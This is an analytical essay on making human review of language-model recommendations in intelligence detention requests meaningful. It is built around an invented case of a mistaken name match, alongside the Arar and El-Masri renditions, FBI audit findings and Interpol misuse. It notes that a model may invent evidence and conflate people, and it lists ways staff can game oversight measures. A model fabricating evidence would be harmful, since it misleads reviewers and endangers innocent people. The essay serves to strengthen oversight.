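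### How many wrong flags survive review

Even good reviewers can leave many wrongful requests if the list they receive is mostly wrong. The invented screening example from earlier produced 95 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones. Suppose reviewers approve every correct flag and reject a share *c* of the wrong ones. The share of approved requests that are right is then

95 / (95 + 1,000 × (1 − *c*))

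| Wrong flags that reviewers reject | Wrong requests approved | Share of approved requests that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 20% | 800 | 11% |
| 65% | 350 | 21% |
| 80% | 200 | 32% |
| 95% | 50 | 66% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% |

The 20% and 65% rows roughly match how often the puzzle solvers overruled faulty advice and how often the skin specialists kept a right answer. Neither figure is an estimate for intelligence officers, but nothing in the medical trials suggests that 99% is realistic. To meet the earlier example's threshold of nine in ten approved requests being right, reviewers would have to reject about 98.9% of the wrong flags.

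If officers kept 95% of the flags on this list, as Spanish police did with their scores, they would approve about 1,040 requests, of which at most 95 could be right.

The same reviewers would seem much more accurate if they were given a different list. Among the 1,000 people already under investigation in the earlier example, the less accurate version of the model produced 190 correct flags and 160 wrong ones. If reviewers approved all the correct flags and rejected 80% of the wrong ones, 32 wrong flags would remain, and about 86% of the approved requests would be right. A service therefore can't judge its reviewers by how many of their approved requests are sound unless it also knows what share of the flags were correct before review.

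If two reviewers each independently rejected 80% of the wrong flags, 40 wrong flags would remain instead of 200, and 70% of the approved requests would be right. The improvement would probably be much smaller in practice, because the wrong flags that get past the first reviewer are the ones that look most like real couriers.

The assumption that reviewers approve every correct flag is also optimistic. If they rejected 95% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, the share of sound requests would fall only from 66% to 63%, but the service would miss nine or ten more couriers.

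One officer would need more than 20 months to review all 1,095 flags afresh at three hours each, but only about six hours at 20 seconds each. A service would do better to shorten the list first than to rush the reviews, as it will be tempted to do when under pressure to clear the list. Cutting the wrong flags from 1,000 to 100 before anyone opened a file would remove as many of them as reviewers who reject 90%, and leave officers about 200 files to read instead of 1,095.

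## Carrying out the review and checking that it is real

Nine hours is enough to review R.'s file properly if the service does things in the right order. Some checks depend on other offices that may take hours to reply, so the service has to send those requests first. The reviewer should also read the evidence before the model's recommendation, because it is hard to judge a file afresh after reading the recommendation.

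### Who does the review

The duty officer who asked for the assessment knows the file and could start immediately, but may already believe that R. is a courier. The FBI has long relied on people in a similar position to check its applications to a secret court for permission to monitor suspects. The agent running the investigation collects a document to support every factual statement, and the agent's supervisor confirms that each statement has that support. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), by the US Justice Department's inspector general, accepts that these two people can do the check most efficiently but warns that they are also more prone to confirmation bias. It recommends that the FBI consider adding someone independent.

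A colleague from another team is less likely to share the duty officer's suspicion. A service that sends many requests could instead set up a permanent review desk, whose staff would improve with practice but might start approving files out of habit. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a guide for EU institutions, suggests limiting the workload on each shift and rotating staff between tasks.

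The deciding officer has already read the assessment of R., so the service needs a reviewer who hasn't. It picks an officer from another desk who is cleared to read both the intercepts and the partner's report, and calls in a linguist. Nobody tells either of them what the model recommended.

The reviewer must also be able to refuse without being punished. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, cites an adviser who recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct the categories, because the ministry would check and staff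 would "have to explain themselves".

A service can remove one such deterrent by requiring the same written reasons for an approval as for a rejection. If only rejections need explaining, approval is the easier choice on a busy night. Targets for the number of requests processed would also encourage approval. According to EDPS, many employees in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments, processed debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

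### Reading the file before the recommendation

The service could give the reviewer the assessment and the original sources together so that they are quick to compare, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that people tend to judge later information against whatever they saw first. The experiments on deciding before seeing an AI's advice had mixed results, but deciding first adds little work here because the reviewer has to read the originals anyway.

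The duty officer therefore prepares the file without the assessment. The file must contain whole conversations, not only the messages the model cited. The question sent with it should also be neutral. "Is R. a courier?" would reveal the recommendation, so the duty officer asks who the people in the conversations are and what they are planning.

The linguist finds that the messages come from two conversations on two phones. In one, the family jokes about the sweets. In the other, someone agrees to carry a package for the armed group. The people using the two phones have the same name in the English translation, and the model had treated them as one person.

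The reviewer writes down a first view in a few lines: the conversation about the package is alarming and the one about the sweets isn't, but nothing so far shows that the person with the package is on R.'s flight. If the reviewer later approves the request, an auditor can compare the two records and ask whether the assessment contained a new fact or the reviewer just deferred to it.

### Tracing the claims that matter

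The reviewer now opens the assessment. The case against R. depends on three claims: the passenger is the person who agreed to carry the package, this trip is the delivery, and the partner's report independently confirms the story. The reviewer looks for the original source of each claim.

The FBI requires support for every statement, however minor, and its record suggests that such a check can find many small faults. In 2020 the inspector general's staff compared 25 surveillance applications with their supporting files. Horowitz (2020) reported problems in all 25, with an average of about 20 each, in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. The Justice Department later told the court about 209 errors in a group of 29 applications, but considered only four of them material. A reviewer with nine hours can therefore reasonably concentrate on the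 claims that would defeat the request if wrong.

Small errors can reveal that two reports share a source. The partner's report on R. misspells the name of a hotel in the same way as a report that the reviewer's own service wrote a month earlier. The reviewer follows the source reference at the bottom of the partner's report to that earlier report, which summarised the conversation about the package. Both reports repeat one source, so the partner hasn't confirmed anything.

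If the model produced a new assessment before R.'s next trip, the reviewer would have to trace the old claims again. Horowitz found that some FBI agents checked only the new statements when they renewed an application. In one case, mistakes in the first application reappeared in every renewal.

Software that displays each claim beside its source should make this work faster, but it may not make the reviewer more accurate. In one of the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A service therefore shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that the display works.

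### Checking identity separately

In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly matched a fingerprint from Spain's investigation of the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and two more examiners agreed. JURIST's *FBI Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) summarises the inspector general's finding that "sloppy work" led to his arrest and detention. According to DOJ OIG, an international panel later concluded that knowing the first examiner's answer had "tainted" the other two examinations. It recommended blind verification, in which the person checking a match doesn't know what anyone else concluded.

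According to DOJ OIG, the FBI Laboratory announced that it would introduce blind verification with "decoy non-matches". An examiner who knows that some pairs are decoys can't assume that every pair matches.

A service could use the same method for names. The duty officer gives a second reviewer the conversation about the package, R.'s booking, and the bookings of five other passengers whose names are spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet. The reviewer has to say which passenger, if any, is the person in the conversation. A phone number or birth date that appeared in both the conversation and a booking would identify the passenger, but there isn't one, and the reviewer can't tell R. from the other five.

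The estimate that the model's whole conclusion is about 73% likely to be right assumed a 90% chance that the name match was right. With 20 passengers fitting the spelling, as in the earlier example, that chance is at most 5%, which reduces the 73% to about 4%.

The service also has an old visa application from R., which arrives in the fifth hour and gives R.'s name in its original script. That name differs by one letter from the name in the package conversation, so they are probably two people whose names officials spell the same way in English.

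The difference could still be a typing mistake. Suppose people mistype that letter 2% of the time, and half the innocent passengers with this English spelling have the other name. A mismatch is then 25 times as likely if R. is innocent as if R. is the person in the conversation, and the chance that R. is that person falls from 5% to about 0.2%. Because so many passengers share each name, a match alone would have raised the chance only to about 9%, which is too low to justify detention.

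### Looking for an innocent explanation

The reviewer next asks what the file would look like if R. were innocent. The reviewer can ask the language model to argue R.'s side. It can search the whole file in minutes, but it may invent evidence for R. as easily as against R., so the reviewer has to check whatever it finds. The service could also assign a colleague to argue for R., which is slower but may bring in knowledge that isn't in the file, such as the dates of local holidays.

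This step checks for omissions. The FBI's procedure covered only whether documents supported the statements in an application. Justice Department lawyers did not begin checking a sample of applications for missing information until May 2020, according to DOJ OIG.

R.'s reviewer finds that all four flights since March coincided with family events mentioned in the cousin's conversation. This doesn't prove R. is innocent, because a courier might use a family visit as cover. But it explains the travel pattern without involving the armed group, and that pattern was the main reason to think R. was travelling on someone else's behalf.

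### Deciding within nine hours

| Hours since the assessment | What the service does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to ½ | Chooses a reviewer and linguist; requests the visa application; asks the partner for its source | Nothing yet |
| ½ to 2½ | Reads the original messages and travel records; records a first view | The death threat is a joke, and there are two phones |
| 2½ to 3½ | Opens the assessment and traces its main claims | Two reports repeat one source |
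| 3½ to 5 | Compares six bookings; checks the name in the original script | Two people share one English spelling |
| 5 to 6 | Looks for an innocent explanation | The flights match family events |
| 6 to 7 | Writes reasons; the deciding officer decides | The evidence doesn't support detention |
| 7 to 9 | Waits for late replies or arranges a milder measure | Depends on the replies |

The reviewer can approve the detention request, reject it or ask for more evidence. Asking for more evidence is sensible when a particular document could change the answer, but an officer might also do it to avoid saying no. Each request for evidence should therefore name the missing fact and set a deadline. If the fact doesn't arrive in time, the service doesn't ask for detention, though this means a slow partner can cause the service to miss a real courier.

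With the visa application in the file, the reviewer rejects the request and the deciding officer agrees. The service should now look for the owner of the other phone. If it had asked for R.'s arrest, it might have stopped looking for the real courier.

Suppose instead that the visa application hadn't arrived before the plane landed. The chance that R. is the person in the conversation would still be at most 5%, far too low for detention, but the service might not want to ignore it. It could ask the local police to question R. briefly or to observe R. after landing. An officer who questions R. can look at the passport, which may show the name in its original script and so settle the doubt in a minute. But questioning would alert a real courier. Skilled observation would avoid this, but it takes a team of officers and intrudes on R.'s family.

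Nothing in the file distinguishes R from the other 19 passengers, so a reviewer can test a proposed action by asking whether the service would do the same to all 20. It is reasonable to check 20 passports at the border, but probably not to follow 20 people around a city when at least 19 of them are innocent.

### Written reasons and a complete record

A signature is the quickest record of a review, but it doesn't show that the reviewer opened the file. FBI supervisors had to sign a form saying they had confirmed the support for every fact. DOJ OIG generally found no other record of their reviews, so it couldn't tell how thorough they had been, but the number of errors they missed raised serious doubts.

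Half a page of reasons should be enough for R. The reviewer should list the documents they opened, the facts that decided the matter, and the evidence that would have changed the decision. An auditor can check a reason like "the phone numbers differ, and so do the names in the original script", but not "insufficient evidence". The reviewer should write the reasons personally, as with the Directive 203 checklist.

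The service then has to preserve everything it would need to reconstruct what happened:

- the original messages, records and reports
- the prompt, including the duty officer's question
- the model's exact version and settings, and the passages it retrieved
- its full output, before anyone edited it
- the reviewer's first view, final reasons and decision, with times

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and developers often replace one version with another, so running the model again next year is no substitute for keeping its original answer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, tested one model on one task. It calls for further work using fixed model versions and repeated runs, so that researchers can separate the effects of system changes from ordinary variation between answers.

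Caputo proposes a separate "Model and System Dossier" that would record each government AI system's purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. He also wants rules for deciding when an update is large enough to require a new legal procedure. The dossier would help an auditor who suspected that a new version was confusing names more often, but R.'s own file would still have to show which version the service had used in R.'s case.

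Agencies can lose these records through carelessness. Of more than 7,000 FBI surveillance applications from January 2015 to March 2020, at least 183 had a missing or incomplete supporting file. FBI policy required agents to create the files but did not specify how long to keep them, and some probably went missing when an agent moved to another office. Keeping everything forever would also be wrong, since R.'s file now contains an innocent family's private messages. The service could lock the file so that only auditors and complaint bodies can open it, and delete it after a fixed period.

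### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% pass both.

Now suppose the second reviewer simply follows the first in half of the cases the first missed. Those cases, 10% of all wrong recommendations, pass automatically. The second reviewer examines the other 10% properly and misses a fifth of them, which adds 2%. In total, 12% pass both reviewers, three times as many as when the reviewers work independently.

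Nurses often check each other's work before giving a patient a dangerous drug, so hospitals have tested double-checking for years, with disappointing results. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses performed more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% of them were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors.

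An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two, about 29% fewer. A second nurse who independently caught 80% of the errors would have reduced the rate to about 0.6. According to the article, double-checking also spreads responsibility, so each nurse may rely on the other to be careful.

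EDPS distinguishes between reviewing in sequence, where the second person confirms or challenges the first person's decision, and reviewing in parallel, where neither knows what the other decided. Reviewing in sequence takes less work, because the second person can concentrate on the doubtful points. But for a detention request, reviewing in parallel is worth the extra time, because it makes it harder for one reviewer to defer to the other.

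Two reviewers who work separately are still not fully independent if they depend on the same linguist, because one mistranslation can mislead them both. A second linguist would help more than another officer reading the same English translation. If the service can spare a second person for only an hour, checking identity is probably the best use of that time, because the check is short and everything else depends on it.

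Requiring two approvals also blocks more sound requests, as requiring the officer and the model to agree did. If each reviewer rejects 10% of sound requests and their mistakes are independent, together they will block 19%.

The EDPS checklist recommends a documented process for settling disagreements, with senior managers involved where necessary. A manager could easily use this process to get around an inconvenient refusal. A better rule for detention is that, when reviewers disagree, the request goes out only if new evidence persuades the one who objected. The deciding officer can arrange a milder measure in the meantime.

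### Three hundred approvals and no rejections

A service can follow all these steps on paper while its reviewers approve everything. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". One simple test is to check whether the reviewer signed before the message was sent. If the message was sent at 14:10 and the reviewer signed at 14:25, the review could not have affected the decision to send it.

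Auditors often begin with the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject or change. Suppose reviewers approved all of the last 300 recommendations. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong and the reviewers caught every error, they would have approved all 300 only if all 300 were right. The chance of that is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 5 million.

If the model were wrong 5% of the time and the reviewers caught only a tenth of its errors, each recommendation would have a 0.5% chance of being both wrong and rejected. The chance of no rejections in 300 recommendations would then be 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. An auditor who knew the model's error rate could be confident that reviewers who rejected none of the 300 were missing most of its mistakes.

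However, the auditor usually doesn't know the model's error rate. If the model was wrong only 0.5% of the time and the reviewers caught every error, the chance of no rejections would also be 22%. From the count alone, the auditor can't tell whether excellent reviewers checked an excellent model or poor reviewers checked a mediocre one. The auditor can conclude only that the error rate multiplied by the share of errors caught is probably below 1%.

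A high override rate alone doesn't show that the review is real either. Suppose 15 of the 300 recommendations are wrong and a careless reviewer rejects 30% of all 300 at random. On average, the reviewer approves 210 requests, and 10 or 11 of those are wrong, which is the same 5% error rate as before the review. A perfect reviewer would have rejected only the 15 wrong recommendations, for an override rate of 5%.

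A high override rate may also mean that the model is bad. The EDPS checklist advises against using a system at all if people must frequently intervene to prevent harm. The Dutch Data Protection Authority treats the override rate only as a starting point for investigation. The next step is to reopen a sample of the files and check whether reviewers were right to reject the recommendations.

### Planting errors

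A more direct test is to give reviewers recommendations that the auditor knows are wrong. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of bags. According to the EDPS, screeners learn immediately whether they spotted the weapon, which keeps them alert and gives them practice. The Dutch draft suggests similar "mystery-shopping" with misleading data or algorithmic outputs.

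For detention requests, the auditor would write test files about invented people and mix them with real files. Someone outside the review team must keep a list of the tests and be able to stop any test request that a reviewer approves. Otherwise the service might ask a foreign police force to detain an invented person, and the police might detain a real person with the same name.

Suppose reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%. With so few tests, the 95% interval for their true catch rate is roughly 55% to 82%. If they caught 280 of 400, the interval would narrow to about 65% to 74%. However, a small service would struggle to invent 400 believable files.

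The planted errors also help estimate the model's error rate from the 300 approvals. If these reviewers catch about 70% of errors but rejected none of the 300 recommendations, the model's error rate is probably below about 1.4%. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors were as hard to notice as real ones. If they were easier to notice, the reviewers may be missing many of the model's real mistakes.

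An overall catch rate can hide a serious weakness. Reviewers who caught 28 of the 40 errors in the test, or 70%, might have caught all 20 invented references but only 8 of the 20 cases in which the file had confused two people. They would then miss most mistakes like the one in R.'s file. Auditors should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of error separately, even though the smaller numbers make each rate less certain.

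A hospital exercise shows the value of recording the result of each check separately. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff worked through a simulated case with eight planted mistakes and hazards. They identified or avoided a median of six, but only 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the electronic record. The median participant performed one of the seven steps of the required double-check. A form recording only that a double-check had taken place would not have shown that steps were missed.

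The test should include sound recommendations as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. It should also include some people the model did not flag. *Beyond accuracy* points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the model never flags the owner of the second phone, the reviewers of R.'s file can't correct that omission unless someone gives them that person's file too.

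### How staff can game the measures

| Measure | What it can reveal | How staff can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers who approve everything | Reject weak files at random, or count trivial edits as changes |
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Plant obvious errors, or warn colleagues about the test |
| Time spent and documents opened | Reviews too short to be real | Leave the file open and click through it |
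| Disagreement between two reviewers | Second reviewers who copy the first | Agree privately, then record separate views |
| Repeat review of old files | Errors that the first review missed | Repair the file before the auditor arrives |

The last problem has happened at the FBI, though not necessarily through dishonesty. The bureau and the Justice Department regularly checked surveillance applications for accuracy, but they told field offices in advance which application they would examine, which gave staff time to find documents that should already have been in the file. Horowitz noted that this method should find fewer unsupported facts than checking the original file as it stood.

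Those announced checks found about 390 problems in 42 applications, or roughly nine each, while the inspector general's staff found about 20 in each application they reviewed. The comparison isn't exact, because the inspector general's staff counted a fact as unsupported even if proof existed elsewhere. Justice Department lawyers have since said they will stop announcing in advance which applications they will examine.

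The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example of the share of decisions to re-examine, and says the sample should include different outcomes. For detention requests, that is probably too small. If reviewers approved 15 wrong requests among 300, a random sample of 30 would have about a 20% chance of missing all 15. A service that sends only a few hundred requests a year could re-examine every one, but the result would still come too late for anyone already detained.

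Monitoring can make reviewers worse at their job. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns that monitoring may discourage reviewers from openly questioning the algorithm, especially if they expect punishment for a mistake. A service could use planted tests mainly for training and examine an individual's record only after repeated failures. A careless officer could then more easily go unnoticed for a while, but reviewers who fear every test may learn to recognise the tests instead of the errors.

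Someone also has to act on the results. FBI headquarters received the reports of those 390 problems but did not analyse them together to find patterns or assess whether its checks were working. In the planted-error example, where reviewers caught only 8 of 20 confused identities, the useful response would be to require a second, blind identity check for every detention request and then test the reviewers again.

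## What the sending service must disclose and the receiving country must check

R.'s reviewer found the mistakes by reading the file. If a less careful officer had approved the request, the airport police would have received perhaps five sentences stating that R. was a courier for an armed group. They would have known nothing about the two phones or the 19 other passengers whose names fit the spelling, and could reasonably have assumed that a professional service had checked its facts.

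They would also have controlled what happened next, including whether to hand R. to a third country. Review in the sending country is therefore not enough. The request must contain what the receiving police need to judge it, and the police must check some things themselves.

### How originator control can hide a model

Services usually share intelligence on the condition that the recipient won't pass it on or use it for a new purpose without the supplying service's consent. Intelligence officers call this originator control, and they call the written conditions on a document caveats. The rule protects sources, because a report that partners forwarded freely might reach a government that could identify them.

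It also discourages questions, since asking how a partner knows something often means asking about its source. Suppose a partner's language model matches R.'s name to an intercepted message, and the partner tells R.'s service only that "R. has links to the group." The service repeats this to the airport police and attributes it to "a reliable partner". The police can't question the partner, and the service can't tell them a model was involved because it doesn't know, so a guess about spelling looks like a finding that two governments share.

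Caveats should be kept, because they can also protect the person the intelligence describes. For example, a caveat can forbid the recipient to use a report as grounds for deporting someone. It would be better to add a caveat stating that a model produced the match and nobody has checked it than to abolish them. Every later recipient would have to keep that sentence with the claim, and it reveals nothing about the source.

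### Maher Arar

In October 2001, officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) watched Maher Arar, an engineer with Canadian and Syrian citizenship, meet Abdullah Almalki, whom they were investigating for suspected links to al-Qaeda. The two men walked in the rain and talked for 20 minutes. Arar had also named Almalki as his emergency contact on a rental application. The investigators never considered Arar a suspect, but the Arar Commission, a public inquiry led by the judge Dennis O'Connor, accepted in its *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006) that these facts justified taking an interest in him.

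But later that month the RCMP asked American customs to look out for Arar and his wife, Monia Mazigh, and described the couple as Islamic extremists with suspected links to al-Qaeda. It had no basis for describing either of them this way. In other documents it called Arar a suspect or a target, and it included him in a diagram titled "Bin Laden's Associates". When Almalki's brother said he wasn't sure whether Almalki and Arar did business together, the officers wrote in their notes that the two men did, and the RCMP gave that error to the Americans too.

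RCMP policy required officers to screen information for relevance and reliability and attach caveats before sharing it. The investigators believed that an arrangement made after the September 11 attacks had suspended these rules, though senior officers had not intended it to. In April 2002 the investigators gave American agencies three CDs containing their entire database, unscreened and without caveats.

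On 26 September 2002 Arar landed in New York to change planes on his way home. The FBI had told the RCMP he was coming, and the investigators faxed a list of questions for him. The fax stated falsely that he had been near Washington on the day of the attacks. It also said that he had refused an interview and left Canada suddenly soon afterwards. In fact he had agreed to an interview on conditions his lawyer recommended, and he had left five months later.

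American officials held Arar for 12 days. On 4 October the RCMP told them it could not link him to al-Qaeda, but it didn't correct its earlier descriptions of him. The next day an FBI agent said on the phone that the United States lacked the evidence to charge him. American immigration officials nevertheless ruled on 7 October that he was a member of al-Qaeda, and flew him to Jordan the following day. From there he was taken to Syria, where he was held for nearly a year and tortured by military intelligence officers. The Arar Commission found no evidence that he had committed an offence or threatened Canada's security.

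While Arar was in custody in Syria, Canada's foreign ministry received a summary of a statement he had made there. It passed the summary to the RCMP and the Canadian intelligence service without warning them that the statement was probably a product of torture, and some officials became more suspicious of him. If the RCMP's false descriptions of Arar helped send him to Syria, they also contributed to the statement that seemed to confirm them.

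The American government refused to take part in the inquiry, so O'Connor could not be certain why it had removed Arar. He concluded that American officials had very likely relied on information from the RCMP, and found no evidence that any Canadian official had agreed to the removal.

An officer who had to write down the evidence for the label "Islamic extremist" before sending the October 2001 request would have found none. O'Connor thought proper screening would have prevented most, if not all, of the inaccuracies. But the check that would most certainly have kept Arar out of Syria was an honest assessment of the risk of torture, which was the Americans' responsibility. It would have ruled out Syria even if everything the RCMP wrote about him had been true. Fox News' *U.S. Sent Canadian to Syrian Prison on Inaccurate Information* quotes O'Connor as writing that the Americans removed Arar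 despite "his statements that he would be tortured if sent there". Arar had asked to go to Canada.

### Khaled El-Masri

On 31 December 2003 Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, took a bus to Macedonia for a short holiday. Border officers suspected that his new passport was a forgery. They checked Interpol's records and found no warrant for him.

*El-Masri v. the Former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2012) quotes a Council of Europe investigator who, citing a confidential source, reported that the Macedonian intelligence service then sent El-Masri's description to the CIA and asked whether he had contact with terrorists. According to the investigator, the CIA said he did and asked the Macedonians to hold him until it could collect him. The CIA's informal answer outweighed the negative result from Interpol.

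Macedonia's government told the Court that El-Masri had stayed at a hotel in Skopje voluntarily, and submitted the hotel bills. The Court didn't believe this account and found that security forces had guarded him there for 23 days without a court order, a lawyer or any contact with the German embassy, and had then handed him to CIA officers at the airport. The CIA flew him to a secret prison in Afghanistan.

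The CIA had confused Khalid El-Masri with a suspect who had a similar name, according to The Local. The CIA Inspector General's *The Rendition and Detention of German Citizen Khalid al-Masri* (2007) describes how little anyone checked. The agency's experts didn't examine his supposedly false passport until March 2004, when they promptly found that it was genuine. Officers had questioned him in English, which he spoke poorly. His supposed connections to an al-Qaeda operative in Sudan were "tenuous, circumstantial". The president had authorised the CIA to detain people who posed a continuing, serious threat or were planning terrorism, but in the cable justifying El-Masri's capture, the agency claimed only that he might know something useful.

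In February, CIA headquarters received advice that there was too little evidence to keep holding him. The unit in charge replied that it "could not resolve the issue of his terrorist affiliation". In other words, he would stay in prison until he proved his innocence. According to the ACLU of Tennessee, he told his interrogators that he couldn't do this without knowing the accusation. By mid-March the agency accepted that it had no grounds to hold him, but it kept him for more than two more months, partly because senior managers wanted to return him without telling the German government. It then released him in Albania.

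The CIA Inspector General found no evidence of physical abuse in the agency's custody. The Court held that El-Masri's treatment at Skopje airport was torture. It found Macedonia responsible for that, for his detention in the hotel, and for his months in Afghanistan.

A call to the German embassy could have shown that El-Masri's passport was genuine, and therefore that his name and date of birth were real. The call might not have freed him, because the two CIA officers most involved insisted that they knew he was "bad". The court order that Macedonian law required was the more reliable check. A judge who asked for the evidence would have learned that the police doubted his passport and that the CIA had answered yes to a question.

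### What Interpol checks, and when

Interpol's lawyers can stop some bad requests before police act on them. They review every proposed red notice, mainly for compliance with two articles of Interpol's constitution. One commits the organisation to the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the other forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters. In 2024, Interpol refused or cancelled 2,462 red notices and diffusions. According to Kanetake's *INTERPOL's Red Notices* (2026), 111 of these conflicted with the human rights article, 194 conflicted with the ban on political and similar matters, and 2,157 failed for other reasons.

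In this review, Interpol's lawyers can catch a missing warrant or a politically motivated charge. They are less likely to catch a name match like the one in R.'s file, because the error was in the original messages and they would see only the bureau's summary.

After Interpol issues a notice, the person named in it can complain to the Commission for the Control of INTERPOL's Files, an independent body that can order Interpol to delete the notice. But fewer than 10% of the 86,000 red notices in circulation are public, according to Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes*, which is why many people learn about theirs at an airport. The Commission is supposed to decide on deletion within nine months of accepting a complaint, which would already be far too long for R. ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL’s Systems* (2026), a report by European defence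 lawyers, says it commonly takes longer.

The gap is larger for diffusions, which reach other countries' police before Interpol reviews them. The French investigative outlet Disclose and the BBC obtained thousands of internal Interpol documents from a whistleblower and published their findings in January 2026. One case concerns Eugene Lavrenchuk, a Ukrainian theatre director who had criticised Vladimir Putin. Italian police arrested him in Naples in December 2021 because of a Russian diffusion accusing him of fraud. Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* reports that he spent 35 days in jail and another two months under house arrest, and that Interpol eventually judged the case political and removed his name.

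The leak suggests that such cases are common. Over ten years, at least 700 people wanted by Russia complained to the Commission and at least 400 of them succeeded, according to Free Russia Forum's *Interpol Shared Travel Data of Russians Living Abroad with Russia* (2026). People with a strong case and a lawyer are the most likely to complain, so these figures don't show that more than half of all Russian requests are abusive. The figures also leave out anyone who never found out why the police had stopped them.

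Governments can also switch to a channel that Interpol watches less closely. In August 2024 police stopped Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, at the border between Albania and Greece because Interpol's database listed her car as stolen. Interpol later removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from that database.

The least supervised channel is the system that national police bureaus use to message each other. It carries tens of millions of messages a year, compared with 27,525 notices and 30,015 diffusions in 2025. Rule changes in 2024 and 2025 bar Interpol's secretariat and the Commission from reading messages they weren't copied on unless they have permission or learn of a possible violation. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026) points out that a government whose red notice Interpol has refused can ask for the same arrest by message the next day.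 According to an internal memo from January 2025, Russia had sent messages about requests that Interpol had already found in breach of its rules.

Interpol has shown that it can check requests before they go out. In March 2022 it began requiring its headquarters to approve every Russian notice and diffusion, and three months later it extended the measures to messages. The measures didn't stop all the abuse. While they were in force, Moscow's bureau obtained information from Turkey about a defector from Putin's security staff. Disclose reports that Interpol has since lifted the measures. In *Misuse of Interpol Red Notices to Target Dissidents a Grave Institutional Failure* (2026), Amnesty International called for an independent investigation and said Interpol must be willing to suspend states that misuse its system.

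Language models could make it harder for Interpol to screen detention requests. In one Russian case that Disclose describes, Interpol's officers noted that the information from the police was "formulaic", which was one sign that something was wrong. A model can turn the same few facts into a different, detailed-sounding account for every suspect. Interpol could require bureaus to state whether a model wrote the summary and to attach the document that supports each important claim.

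The defence lawyers mainly propose that people see a government's arguments before the Commission decides and have about 30 days to reply. At present, people first see those arguments in the decision. Under the proposal, a person whom a model had confused with someone else could point out the wrong birth date before the Commission decided. The review of the Commission's rules continued in 2026, and INTERPOL's *Call for contributions from Civil Society* (2026) invited outside groups to take part. In December, INTERPOL's General Assembly also approved revised quality standards for national bureaus, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). A rule about disclosing the use of models would fit naturally in such standards.

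None of this would help with a request that one intelligence service sends privately to another, because Interpol never sees it. The two countries have to provide the safeguards themselves.

### What a request should state

A detention request should state whether a model was used and for what, which claims a person verified, how confident the service is, what the recipient may do with the information, and how the service will withdraw the request if it turns out to be wrong. One test of this list is to apply it to R.'s invented case, supposing that the plane is about to land and the visa application hasn't arrived.

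| Subject | The model's draft | What the service would have to write |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation | R. is a courier for an armed group | Someone with a similar name agreed to carry a package |
| Identity | Not mentioned | At most a 5% chance that this person is R. |
| Use of a model | Not mentioned | Software translated the messages and matched the names |
| Human checks | Not mentioned | A linguist read the originals; nobody has confirmed the identity |
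| Other sources | A partner service confirms this | The partner's report repeats our own |
| Permitted use | Not mentioned | Compare the passport; do not arrest R. or forward this message |
| Withdrawal | Not mentioned | Lapses at midnight unless we renew it; call this number with questions |

No sensible officer would request detention based on the right-hand column. Filling it in would turn the message into a request to look at a passport, which is what the evidence supports. On the same form, the RCMP would have had to leave a blank beside "Islamic extremist", and the CIA would have had to tell Macedonia that nobody had verified El-Masri's identity.

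The form works only if the sender is honest, so it would do little about governments that invent charges. Even when the sender is honest, airport police may check less if every message ends with "a human has verified this". The service should therefore replace any general assurance with a statement of what the person did, such as comparing two passport numbers. Police may also dismiss a sound request as soon as they read that software was involved. Stating what the software did helps with this, because a machine translation that a linguist has corrected deserves more trust than an unchecked guess about identity.

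The sending service must give two confidence figures, one for whether it has the right person and one for whether that person did what the request describes. The evidence that someone agreed to carry a package for the armed group might be 95% reliable, while the chance that this person is R. is only 5%. An officer who saw only the 95% figure would arrest R.

Withdrawal is difficult. The RCMP's accurate fax of 4 October didn't undo the force's earlier errors, partly because it didn't mention them. Canada later repeatedly asked the United States to take Arar off its terrorist watch list, and American officials refused, according to IRPP's *Arar*. A withdrawal should identify each false claim, state that it was false, and go to everyone who received it. "We no longer require R.'s detention" is not enough, because the police could reasonably conclude that R. is still a suspect.

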